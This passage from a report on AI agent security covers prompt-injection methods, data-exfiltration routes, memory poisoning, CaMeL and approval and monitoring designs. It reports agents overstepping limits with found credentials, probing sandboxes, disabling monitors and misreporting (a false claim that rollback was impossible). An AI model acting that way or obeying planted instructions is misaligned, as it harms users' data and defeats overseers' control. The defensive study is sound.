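The same danger arises when an agent passes part of its work to a sub-agent. The safe rule is that each agent holds no more permissions than the one that called it, or *Pₖ₊₁* ⊆ *Pₖ*, where *Pₖ* is the set of permissions at step *k* of the chain. The last agent then cannot reach anything that was off limits to the first, however long the chain. But if a sub-agent has a broader account of its own, a user with few rights may obtain restricted data through it without any single step looking like a break-in.

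Claude Code applies the rule by giving sub-agents the same allow and block rules as the main session and ignoring any looser permission mode in a sub-agent's own configuration. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the task description before a sub-agent starts, its actions as it works, and its results at the end. If the classifier flags the results, the main agent still receives them, with a warning attached.

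A sub-agent that inherits its parent agent's rules gains no extra permissions, but it can keep ones its smaller task doesn't require. For example, a sub-agent that only has to look up a fact in the documentation doesn't need permission to edit the code. To apply least privilege, a person or program would have to work out a narrower set of permissions for each sub-task.

Delegation spreads data as well as authority. By the time Microsoft dealt with the customer's leaked credential, the credential had spread to the agent's memory, its investigation notes and its sub-agents. Withdrawing a sub-agent's permissions would not have removed the credential from any of these places. Changing the credential would have made the copies harmless, but someone would first have had to know that the agent had exposed it.

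### What narrow access costs

Narrow access blocks useful work along with harmful work, and users find ways around it. Some programs, including Docker, don't run properly inside Claude Code's sandbox. A user can exempt such a program by name, but its commands then run with the user's full access. Microsoft similarly argues that if a person has to approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system manually.

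The Frontier Model Forum considers it promising to grant an agent each permission only when a task requires it and to revoke it immediately afterwards, especially where the risk is high. This is harder for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from the messages in an inbox. The user must either grant access again each day, which defeats much of the purpose of using an agent, or leave the agent with a standing permission that an attacker could use at any time.

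Many users choose the standing permission. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. It reports that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual prompts with its classifier, and they don't measure any resulting damage. Still, they suggest that many policies in use are much looser than the product's defaults. Auto mode now suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on.

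OpenAI advises Codex users to permit precise commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, because a rule that allows all of Python often removes the restriction it was meant to adjust. Similarly, an agent with standing permission to read the inbox and edit the calendar, but not to send mail or open other sites, can do its job every morning without asking for approval. A malicious message could still trick it into adding a false appointment, and if the calendar tool can invite outsiders, the agent could leak private mail in an invitation. The calendar permission would therefore also have to exclude invitations.

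## How can an agent be kept from obeying instructions hidden in what it reads?

An agent with narrow permissions can still obey a stranger within those permissions. Suppose an email agent can read its user's whole mailbox and send mail. A stranger's message tells the agent that the user wants all password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The agent reads this while summarising the morning's mail. If the model treats it as an instruction, the attacker can start taking over the user's other accounts, and the user may never see the evidence. This example is slightly adapted from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) by Simon Willison, a programmer who helped coin the term "prompt injection".

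Willison traces the problem to language models' ability to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful. The harness can put a label around the stranger's email, but the label is text in the same stream as the user's request, and the model has only a learned tendency to respect it. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data, but a language model has no separate input for data.

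### The lethal trifecta

An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Such an agent can read a planted instruction, collect the data and send it to the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposed rule that, at least until better defences exist, no agent in riskier uses should have all three at once. The email agent has all three by default, so its operator must decide which to give up.

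The operator could remove untrusted content by letting the agent process mail only from approved senders. The agent would then ignore new customers, and untrusted text could still get in, because an approved sender can forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account. The operator could remove private data by giving the agent a separate mailbox that receives only invoices. The agent could still answer strangers, but it couldn't look up what the user agreed with a supplier last year. To remove outside communication, the operator could have the agent write drafts for the user to send, or allow mail only to approved recipients. The agent would keep its full view of the mailbox, but it could no longer reply automatically to anyone new.

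According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, outside communication is by far the easiest of these to restrict without making the agent much less useful. But the restriction is easy to leave incomplete, because any web request can carry data out. If an agent loads an image from an address that includes the text of an email, whoever runs that site receives the text.

In 2026, several products had gaps of this kind in their deterministic restrictions. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the agent's own user without approval. The email could include images from an outside site, and opening it could leak download links to the user's files. Claude Cowork allowed connections only to listed sites, but Anthropic's own service was on the list, and the security firm PromptArmor showed that a hijacked agent could upload files to an attacker's account there. In July, the researcher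 Ayush Paul found that Claude's chat product could follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site on which Claude's choice of links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

OpenAI released a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for ChatGPT in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that a planted instruction can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, says the mode is for people at elevated risk, who give up some functions for the added protection. Willison approves of the design but infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined data thief.

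The rule also protects only against data theft. An email agent that cannot send anything can still follow a stranger's instructions to delete messages or give its user a false summary.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Many agents save notes from one session to use in the next. A memory poisoning attack plants false information or instructions in those notes. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), lists writable memory as the typical precondition and a hijacked goal or a lasting back door as the possible results. The Forum adds that an attacker can alter an agent's memory gradually, which makes the change in its behaviour hard to notice.

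Memory can defeat the trifecta rule if an operator applies the rule to each session separately. On Monday, an agent reads strangers' mail but has no access to private files. On Tuesday, it has the files and can send mail, and it reads no mail from strangers, but it does read its notes from Monday. Neither session appears to combine all three conditions, yet a stranger's instruction can reach Tuesday's session through the notes. To prevent this, the harness would have to treat anything the agent wrote after reading a stranger's message as untrusted. That would make memory less useful, since much of what an email agent should remember, such as a supplier's new delivery date, comes from other people's messages.

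### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, gives an agent something like the separation that protects databases. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models, one that plans and one that reads (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

Suppose the user asks the agent to find last month's invoice from a supplier and forward it to the accounts department. The planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

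```
emails  = search_mail(sender="supplier", month="last month")
invoice = ask_reader("Which of these is the invoice?", emails)
forward(invoice, to="accounts")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It searches the mailbox and stores the results under the name `emails` without showing them to the planning model. The reading model, which has no tools, then picks out the invoice. If one of the emails contains the instruction about password resets, that instruction may confuse the reading model, but the model can only return an answer. No line of the program forwards password resets, and nothing in an email can add such a line.

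The interpreter also tracks where each value came from. When the program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, *z* inherits the sources of both, so *S*(*z*) = *S*(*x*) ∪ *S*(*y*), where *S* gives a value's set of sources. The interpreter therefore records that the invoice came from the mailbox and the accounts address came from the user.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. For example, a policy might block messages containing private data unless the recipient is allowed to see it. Forwarding the invoice to accounts passes this check. If the user had instead asked the agent to send the invoice to "the address in the supplier's last message", the address would have come from untrusted text. A policy that accepts only addresses supplied by the user would block that call, even if the supplier's message was harmless.

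None of this depends on recognising an attack, so an attacker gains little by rewording one.

### What CaMeL costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences on simulated banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks. The agents ran on five models, most of them small and cheap, and faced both a fixed attack and attacks adapted to each defence. The table gives the range across the five models for three of the defences and for agents with no defence.

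| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.3–58.6% | 1.8–52.4% | 63–90% |
| PIGuard | A classifier removes text that looks like an injected instruction | 0% | 0.8–28.0% | 33–47% |
| Progent | Software restricts tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request | 0–8.2% | 0.5–7.7% | 58–79% |
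| CaMeL | The plan is fixed before the agent reads anything, and software tracks the data | 0–1.8% | 0–1.8% | 26–53% |

(The adapted attacks had to use new wording, which is partly why they sometimes did worse than the fixed one.)

CaMeL was the most secure of these, but agents using it completed far fewer tasks. On one model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, completion fell from 90% to 39%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent.

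The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial-maintenance tasks. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Set-up also matters, because the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. The researchers therefore had to add a description of each tool's output format. *ToolFence* (2026) compared CaMeL with several defences that filter text or adjust the prompt, and found it significantly slower.

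In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. If the supplier's email says that the invoice is behind a link, an ordinary agent can open the link, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for that. CaMeL is poorly suited to requests that leave the whole plan to outside text, such as "do everything on my to-do list at this web address". These requests are also the most dangerous for an undefended agent. Ma and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of such cases, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified the action and its details.

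### What CaMeL leaves exposed

CaMeL is much better at protecting an agent's choice of actions than at ensuring that the information it handles is accurate. If a criminal sends a convincing fake invoice in the supplier's name, the agent may forward it to accounts, as the user asked. A planted instruction can also cause the reading model to write a false summary, which the program will deliver to the user.

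Untrusted text can also affect which of the plan's existing steps run. Suppose the program forwards an invoice to accounts if it is under $1,000 and to a manager if it is over. An attacker who controls the stated amount can choose which of the two receives the invoice, but can't add a third recipient.

The protection depends on how well people write the policies. If no policy is in force, an attacker who influences a value, such as a recipient's address, can still misdirect a legitimate step. A very strict policy may stop the agent from paying a bill at all, because the payee's account number has to come from the bill. The interpreter also has a known flaw. It can miss indirect influence, where untrusted text determines which branch of the program runs and the program then sets a value that the interpreter still labels as trusted.

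The protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One sub-agent read the applicant database, and another could send chat messages and emails. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address. The coordinator copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

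The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planning model cannot read. They compared it with ordinary CaMeL on tasks from the same family as those Ma and colleagues used. On average across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran its own CaMeL, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL exploited a handover between agents. The researchers ran these tests without security policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating plans from data.

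Models varied widely around the 12.9% average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that the zero may reflect the attacks in their benchmark more than GPT-5.5's resistance, and point to a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model in it. This caution matters because an operator might reasonably doubt that CaMeL is worth its drawbacks if newer models resist nearly every attack without it.

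### Training and classifiers

Developers mostly rely on training models to ignore planted instructions and on classifiers that screen what the agent reads or does. Both let the agent change its plan as it works, which is a large practical advantage over CaMeL, but neither guarantees that the agent won't obey a planted instruction.

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* measures the effect of the model separately from that of its safeguards. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 1.9%. They therefore narrowed the gap between the two models from 5.8 percentage points to 0.5. Anthropic still called prompt injection "far from a solved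 problem".

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which report its tests of each new model, show rapid but uneven progress. VentureBeat reported that results in the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely by type of work. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without added safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% chance per attempt would make success almost certain long before the 200th, so some set-ups evidently resisted every attempt while others failed quickly.

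In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the July card for Claude Opus 5 gave an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test that allowed attackers 15 attempts, the rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

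Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions, also did well in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of the 720 attempts against three Claude models succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such classifier could catch a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions install a second, malicious package.

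Finding no successful attacks in a test also doesn't rule out a real risk. If *n* independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is about 2.3% for 129 scenarios and about 0.4% for 720 attempts. But the 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and they aren't fully independent because repeated attempts on one scenario tend to fail together. Dividing by 72 instead gives a limit of about 4%. These limits also assume that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but real attackers will look for ones that don't.

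Detection alone has repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt to it. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through as many as 28% of those adapted to evade it. It also removed harmless text that agents needed, so they completed few tasks. A better classifier would remove less of this text, but it would still have trouble detecting an attack that contains no visible instruction. For example, a bill with a criminal's account number looks like any other bill, and the user has asked the agent to pay it.

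The newest models seem much harder to hijack than those of a year earlier. Training and classifiers may well be enough for an agent that reads public web pages and has access to nothing worth stealing. For an agent with access to a company's whole mailbox, a success rate of 2% after 15 attempts is still high, because an attacker can send more than 15 emails. That agent also needs a limit on where it can send data, one that holds even when the model is fooled.

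### The Binance theft

In September 2025, Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection, and that people might not take it seriously until someone did. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, and one of Binance's own AI tools contributed to the theft.

The attackers had spent months getting into Binance's systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). A security expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* also said the exchange's own AI tools became part of the attack. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to Cabral's *Binance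 says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). Its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets.

These accounts do not establish how the attackers took control of the tool, so the theft is not a confirmed case of prompt injection. The attackers may have planted instructions in something the tool read, used an engineer's stolen credentials, or altered the software. Binance's decision to withdraw credentials suggests that stolen access played some part in the attack. Which defence would have helped depends on the method. CaMeL and injection classifiers assume that the user's orders are genuine, so they offer little protection against an attacker who is logged in as an engineer. A limit on what the tool could reach, enforced outside the tool, would have applied to the attacker's orders too.

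## Which actions should need approval, and does approval work?

An agent can make serious mistakes while staying within the permissions set before a task starts. An agent allowed to send email can send a customer the wrong file, and one allowed to spend money can buy the wrong thing. Operators therefore also limit actions that the permissions allow, sometimes by requiring someone to approve them first.

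*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, proposes seven practices for agents, one of which is to limit their actions and require approval for some of them. It describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The company running the assistant could have required explicit approval, the user could have withheld the ability to make purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

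### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

An agent that buys a plane ticket by mistake does more harm than one that buys the wrong bag of flour, because the ticket costs more and the user can't return it. According to the *Operator System Card*, OpenAI sorted the actions of Operator, a browsing agent it released in early 2025, by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator was supposed to ask before buying a pair of shoes, and OpenAI barred it from trading stocks. Sorting actions this way gives four broad cases, each suited to different limits.

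| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | Drafting an email, or editing a file with a saved history: let the agent act | Sending a routine reply, or buying groceries: cap the amount and the rate |
| **Serious harm** | Replacing live software with a new version: dry run, staged execution, rollback | Deleting a live database and its backups, or transferring someone's savings: approval gate or ban |

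A spending cap limits losses without anyone having to judge each purchase. The software vendor Beeble says users must set a limit when agents buy through Visa, such as $200 per transaction or a monthly total. A per-transaction cap gives little protection against an agent that keeps buying, since a hundred purchases at $200 come to $20,000, whereas a monthly cap limits the total regardless of the number of purchases.

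Rate limits do the same for actions that don't involve money. If an agent may delete *r* records an hour and someone notices the problem after *t* hours, it can delete at most *rt* records. With a limit of ten an hour, an agent that goes wrong for 12 hours overnight might delete 120 records instead of the whole table. Time limits can apply to a task or to a request for approval. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups such limits into a budget for money, time, energy and the amount of text the model processes, which the agent receives along with its goal.

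A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. In the DataTalks.Club accident, a dry run of Terraform's destroy command would have listed the course platform's database for deletion, though someone would still have had to read the list. In staged execution, the agent does a small part of the task first, such as emailing ten of 10,000 customers, and waits for a check before continuing. Rollback restores an earlier state after something goes wrong.

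An operator can often make a dangerous action reversible by delaying it. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended its delay on deletions to cover those made through its API. A mail service could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. Such delays require less attention than approval gates because nobody has to do anything unless there is a problem, but they can't help once a stranger has read a leaked password.

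An operator can ban any action that no legitimate task requires. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with written rules and with a gate that refused destructive operations. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, so the agents seldom tried anything forbidden. With a neutral instruction file and no gate, they carried out a forbidden operation in 4 of 60 runs. One agent, running on a DeepSeek model, tried a forbidden operation seven times with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused each attempt. A control that checked only for a valid credential might have accepted the administrator's token.

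### What consumer agents ask before they act

Operator's mistakes in early testing show why its designers wanted confirmations. Sherwood News reported that it made a consequential mistake 13% of the time in a test of 100 sample tasks, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. OpenAI said its safeguards cut that rate by about 90%, which would leave a little over 1%.

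Operator's confirmations could fail to appear. In February 2025, it spent $31 on a dozen eggs for the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler without asking him first, although it was supposed to ask before any purchase. According to Fowler's account in the NZ Herald, OpenAI told him it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". OpenAI's safeguards relied partly on encouraging the model to follow the confirmation policy, so whether the user was asked depended on the model's behaviour.

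OpenAI's current personal agents, called Dots, have a firmer check on purchases. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which gives a Dot a payment token in place of the user's card details. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. A model can't supply a fingerprint, so this check is harder to skip by mistake than one that relies on the model to ask for approval. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

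Dots also work without being asked. They use read-only tools to read the user's connected apps in the background, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). One early tester's Dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

For apps connected to ChatGPT more generally, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives examples of consequential actions that include:

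- sending a message or an invitation
- creating, editing or deleting a record
- changing access or security settings
- making a purchase
- sharing sensitive personal information

OpenAI may refuse some requests without asking the user. The list of actions that need approval is broad. Creating a record is usually harmless and easy to undo, so users prompted for every new record will answer many prompts that don't matter.

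Grok Bot, a comparable agent from xAI, asks for approval less often. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, an automated reviewer checks each action and lets most run. When an action needs approval, the user gets a card showing the operation and its inputs, sometimes with a warning such as "This can't be undone". The user can allow the action once, save a rule that always allows it, or deny it. Users can also write rules that make certain actions always produce a card. Requests from work that started without the user expire after about ten minutes, so a late answer can't set off an action planned hours earlier. xAI warns that an approval doesn't reverse work already completed.

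### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Michael and Roesner note that this problem is older than AI agents, and that users of earlier permission systems often granted too much when prompts overwhelmed them. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, a user who reads them all spends more than five and a half hours for each danger found, and learns that almost every prompt could have been approved unread.

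Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't by itself show carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them were safe. A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise, and in each session one prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

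These testers worked in an environment made for the study, so they had less to lose than someone whose own database is at stake. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing manual prompts. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were the same throughout.

Many users stop answering prompts altogether. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Anthropic describes this as trust building gradually. It also cautions that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may only reflect users setting it up as they had always wanted (reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*,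 2026).

Blockchain News reported that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That suits a long coding task, where users can correct a mistake, but it is little use against a single command that deletes a database in a few seconds.

### What an automated reviewer sees

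By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In this mode, a classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons. First, the agent's explanations might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Second, instructions planted by a stranger usually arrive in tool results, so removing those results keeps the instructions away from the classifier.

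The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second, a slower check in which the model reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
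|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic therefore accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions. Out of 1,000 harmless actions, the quick check alone would stop about 85 and the full system about four.

The system misses 17% of dangerous actions on average. If one of 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous, a dangerous action gets through in about one task in six, and roughly five of every six blocks are false alarms. If ten are dangerous, 1.7 get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 84% (1 − 0.83¹⁰), assuming the misses are independent. The 17% rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, which are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

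A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route, so most false alarms lead to just one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 false alarms.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the shared history to do it. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change it tried outweighed the benefits.

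Other tests gave different miss rates because they used different actions. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to get past auto mode. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements.

### When nobody has said what is allowed

Miss rates are much higher when the user's request is vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the automated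 reviewer approved the deletion.

Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an earlier test of Claude Code's auto mode on ambiguous tasks, in which 81% of out-of-scope actions went through. Some of them never reached the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions that did reach it.

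These figures overstate the reviewers' faults. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' tests, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool's output. A human reviewer with the same information would have had to guess too. The benchmark's designers made the requests ambiguous on purpose, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary requests cause these problems.

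Adding the missing rule, a sentence on what the agent could change, cut the reviewers' miss rates on those actions from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The rule had an even larger effect on the agents, none of which proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs with it included. Switching to a stronger reviewing model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

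Hiding tool results from the reviewer can also hide information needed to judge an action. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. In a common test procedure with the rules stated, reviewers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Anthropic withholds those results because they may contain an attack, which is still a sound reason. As a compromise, ordinary software could look up the job's owner and pass the reviewer only that fact.

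Codex's reviewer made a different kind of mistake that matters for sorting actions by harm. It rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, and approved 16 of them. In 15 of those cases, it mentioned in its reasons that the action was reversible, limited or small. Reversibility is a good reason to skip a prompt for something the user wants done, but it doesn't give an agent authority to delete a colleague's files.

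### Is human approval worth keeping?

If people approve dangerous commands about as readily as safe ones, an approval prompt mainly shifts the blame to whoever clicked. Anthropic's figures support this view for routine prompts. In its experiment, the classifier missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers caught only six of those. If a tester had reviewed every command the classifier allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

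The argument for selective approval is that people respond differently when questions are rare and worth answering. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Plans may also be easier to judge, because they describe an approach in words, while a prompt may show a long shell command. But users may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the 39% rate shows that they pay attention to plans, not necessarily that they notice danger. Anthropic advises users to carefully review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode.

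Asking less often would probably help, but the study suggests it isn't enough, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The content of the prompt also matters. At PocketOS, a user might have approved a prompt containing a storage volume's ID number like any other. A prompt stating that the command would permanently delete the live database and its backups would have been much harder to approve by habit, particularly for someone who had asked only for a routine task in staging.

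The evidence supports using human approval sparingly. Caps, delays and rollback can handle most actions without it, and an automated reviewer is better than a tired person at sorting through the rest. That leaves a small number of serious, irreversible actions for people to approve, where missing a danger would do far more harm than interrupting someone. No study described here measures how well people judge such requests when they are rare and clearly worded, so approval is plausibly useful there, but this is unproven.

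Even an attentive person can judge a request only by the information it shows. If a criminal sends a convincing fake bill, the user may see the expected supplier's name, a reasonable amount and an unfamiliar account number, and approve the payment with a fingerprint. A payment service could compare the account number with those on the supplier's earlier bills and flag the change before asking for approval.

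## How are agents monitored at work, and how are they stopped?

An agent may take thousands of actions in one task, and a person will approve few of them. Operators therefore use monitors, which are programs (often other models) that review the agent's actions or reasoning and can raise an alarm or pause the work. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, for example, checks individual actions before they run. Other monitors follow a whole task or review it afterwards. An alarm is useful only if a person or program can stop the agent in time.

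### What a monitor reads

Monitors work from four kinds of material, and each leaves something out.

| Material | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | What the agent tried to do | Its purpose, and effects that depend on data elsewhere |
| Logs from other systems, such as the network or a cloud service | What happened, including the effects of any script the agent started | Its purpose |
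| Written reasoning | A plan, sometimes before the agent acts on it | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Activations, the numbers inside the model as it produces text | Signs of behaviour that resembles known examples | Behaviour unlike those examples |

When an agent runs a script it found in a project folder, the tool call contains only the script's name, but a network log may show that the script contacted an unknown server. Logs of an agent's calls and their results are also the best evidence after an accident, because they don't depend on the model's account of itself, which can be unreliable. Replit's agent wrongly told SaaStr that a rollback was impossible, and the agent at PocketOS produced a "confession" of doubtful value.

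The agent must not be able to alter the log or switch off the monitor. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its agents had disabled parts of the company's internal monitoring, according to Rao's *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (2026).

### Before, during or after the action

A monitor that checks each action before it runs can prevent harm, but it must be quick because the agent has to wait for it. A monitor that reviews actions while the agent works causes no delay and can spend longer on suspicious cases, but the agent keeps acting in the meantime. The right choice depends on how fast the harm happens. A single call deleted PocketOS's storage volume, so a monitor could have prevented the loss only by checking that call before it ran. A slower monitor has plenty of time to catch an agent that spends an hour looking for a gap in its sandbox.

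Reviewing sessions afterwards can reveal patterns that no single session shows. OpenAI uses agents and human reviewers to search for customers who misuse its released models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or who copy a model by training another on its outputs. They also look for misbehaviour by the models, and can combine evidence from several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Such reviews come too late to prevent the harm they uncover, as when Anthropic learned belatedly that its models had entered outside systems during tests, but they can still stop an ongoing campaign.

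### OpenAI's long-running model

Checking actions one at a time failed at OpenAI in 2026, after the company began limited internal use of a general-purpose model designed to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

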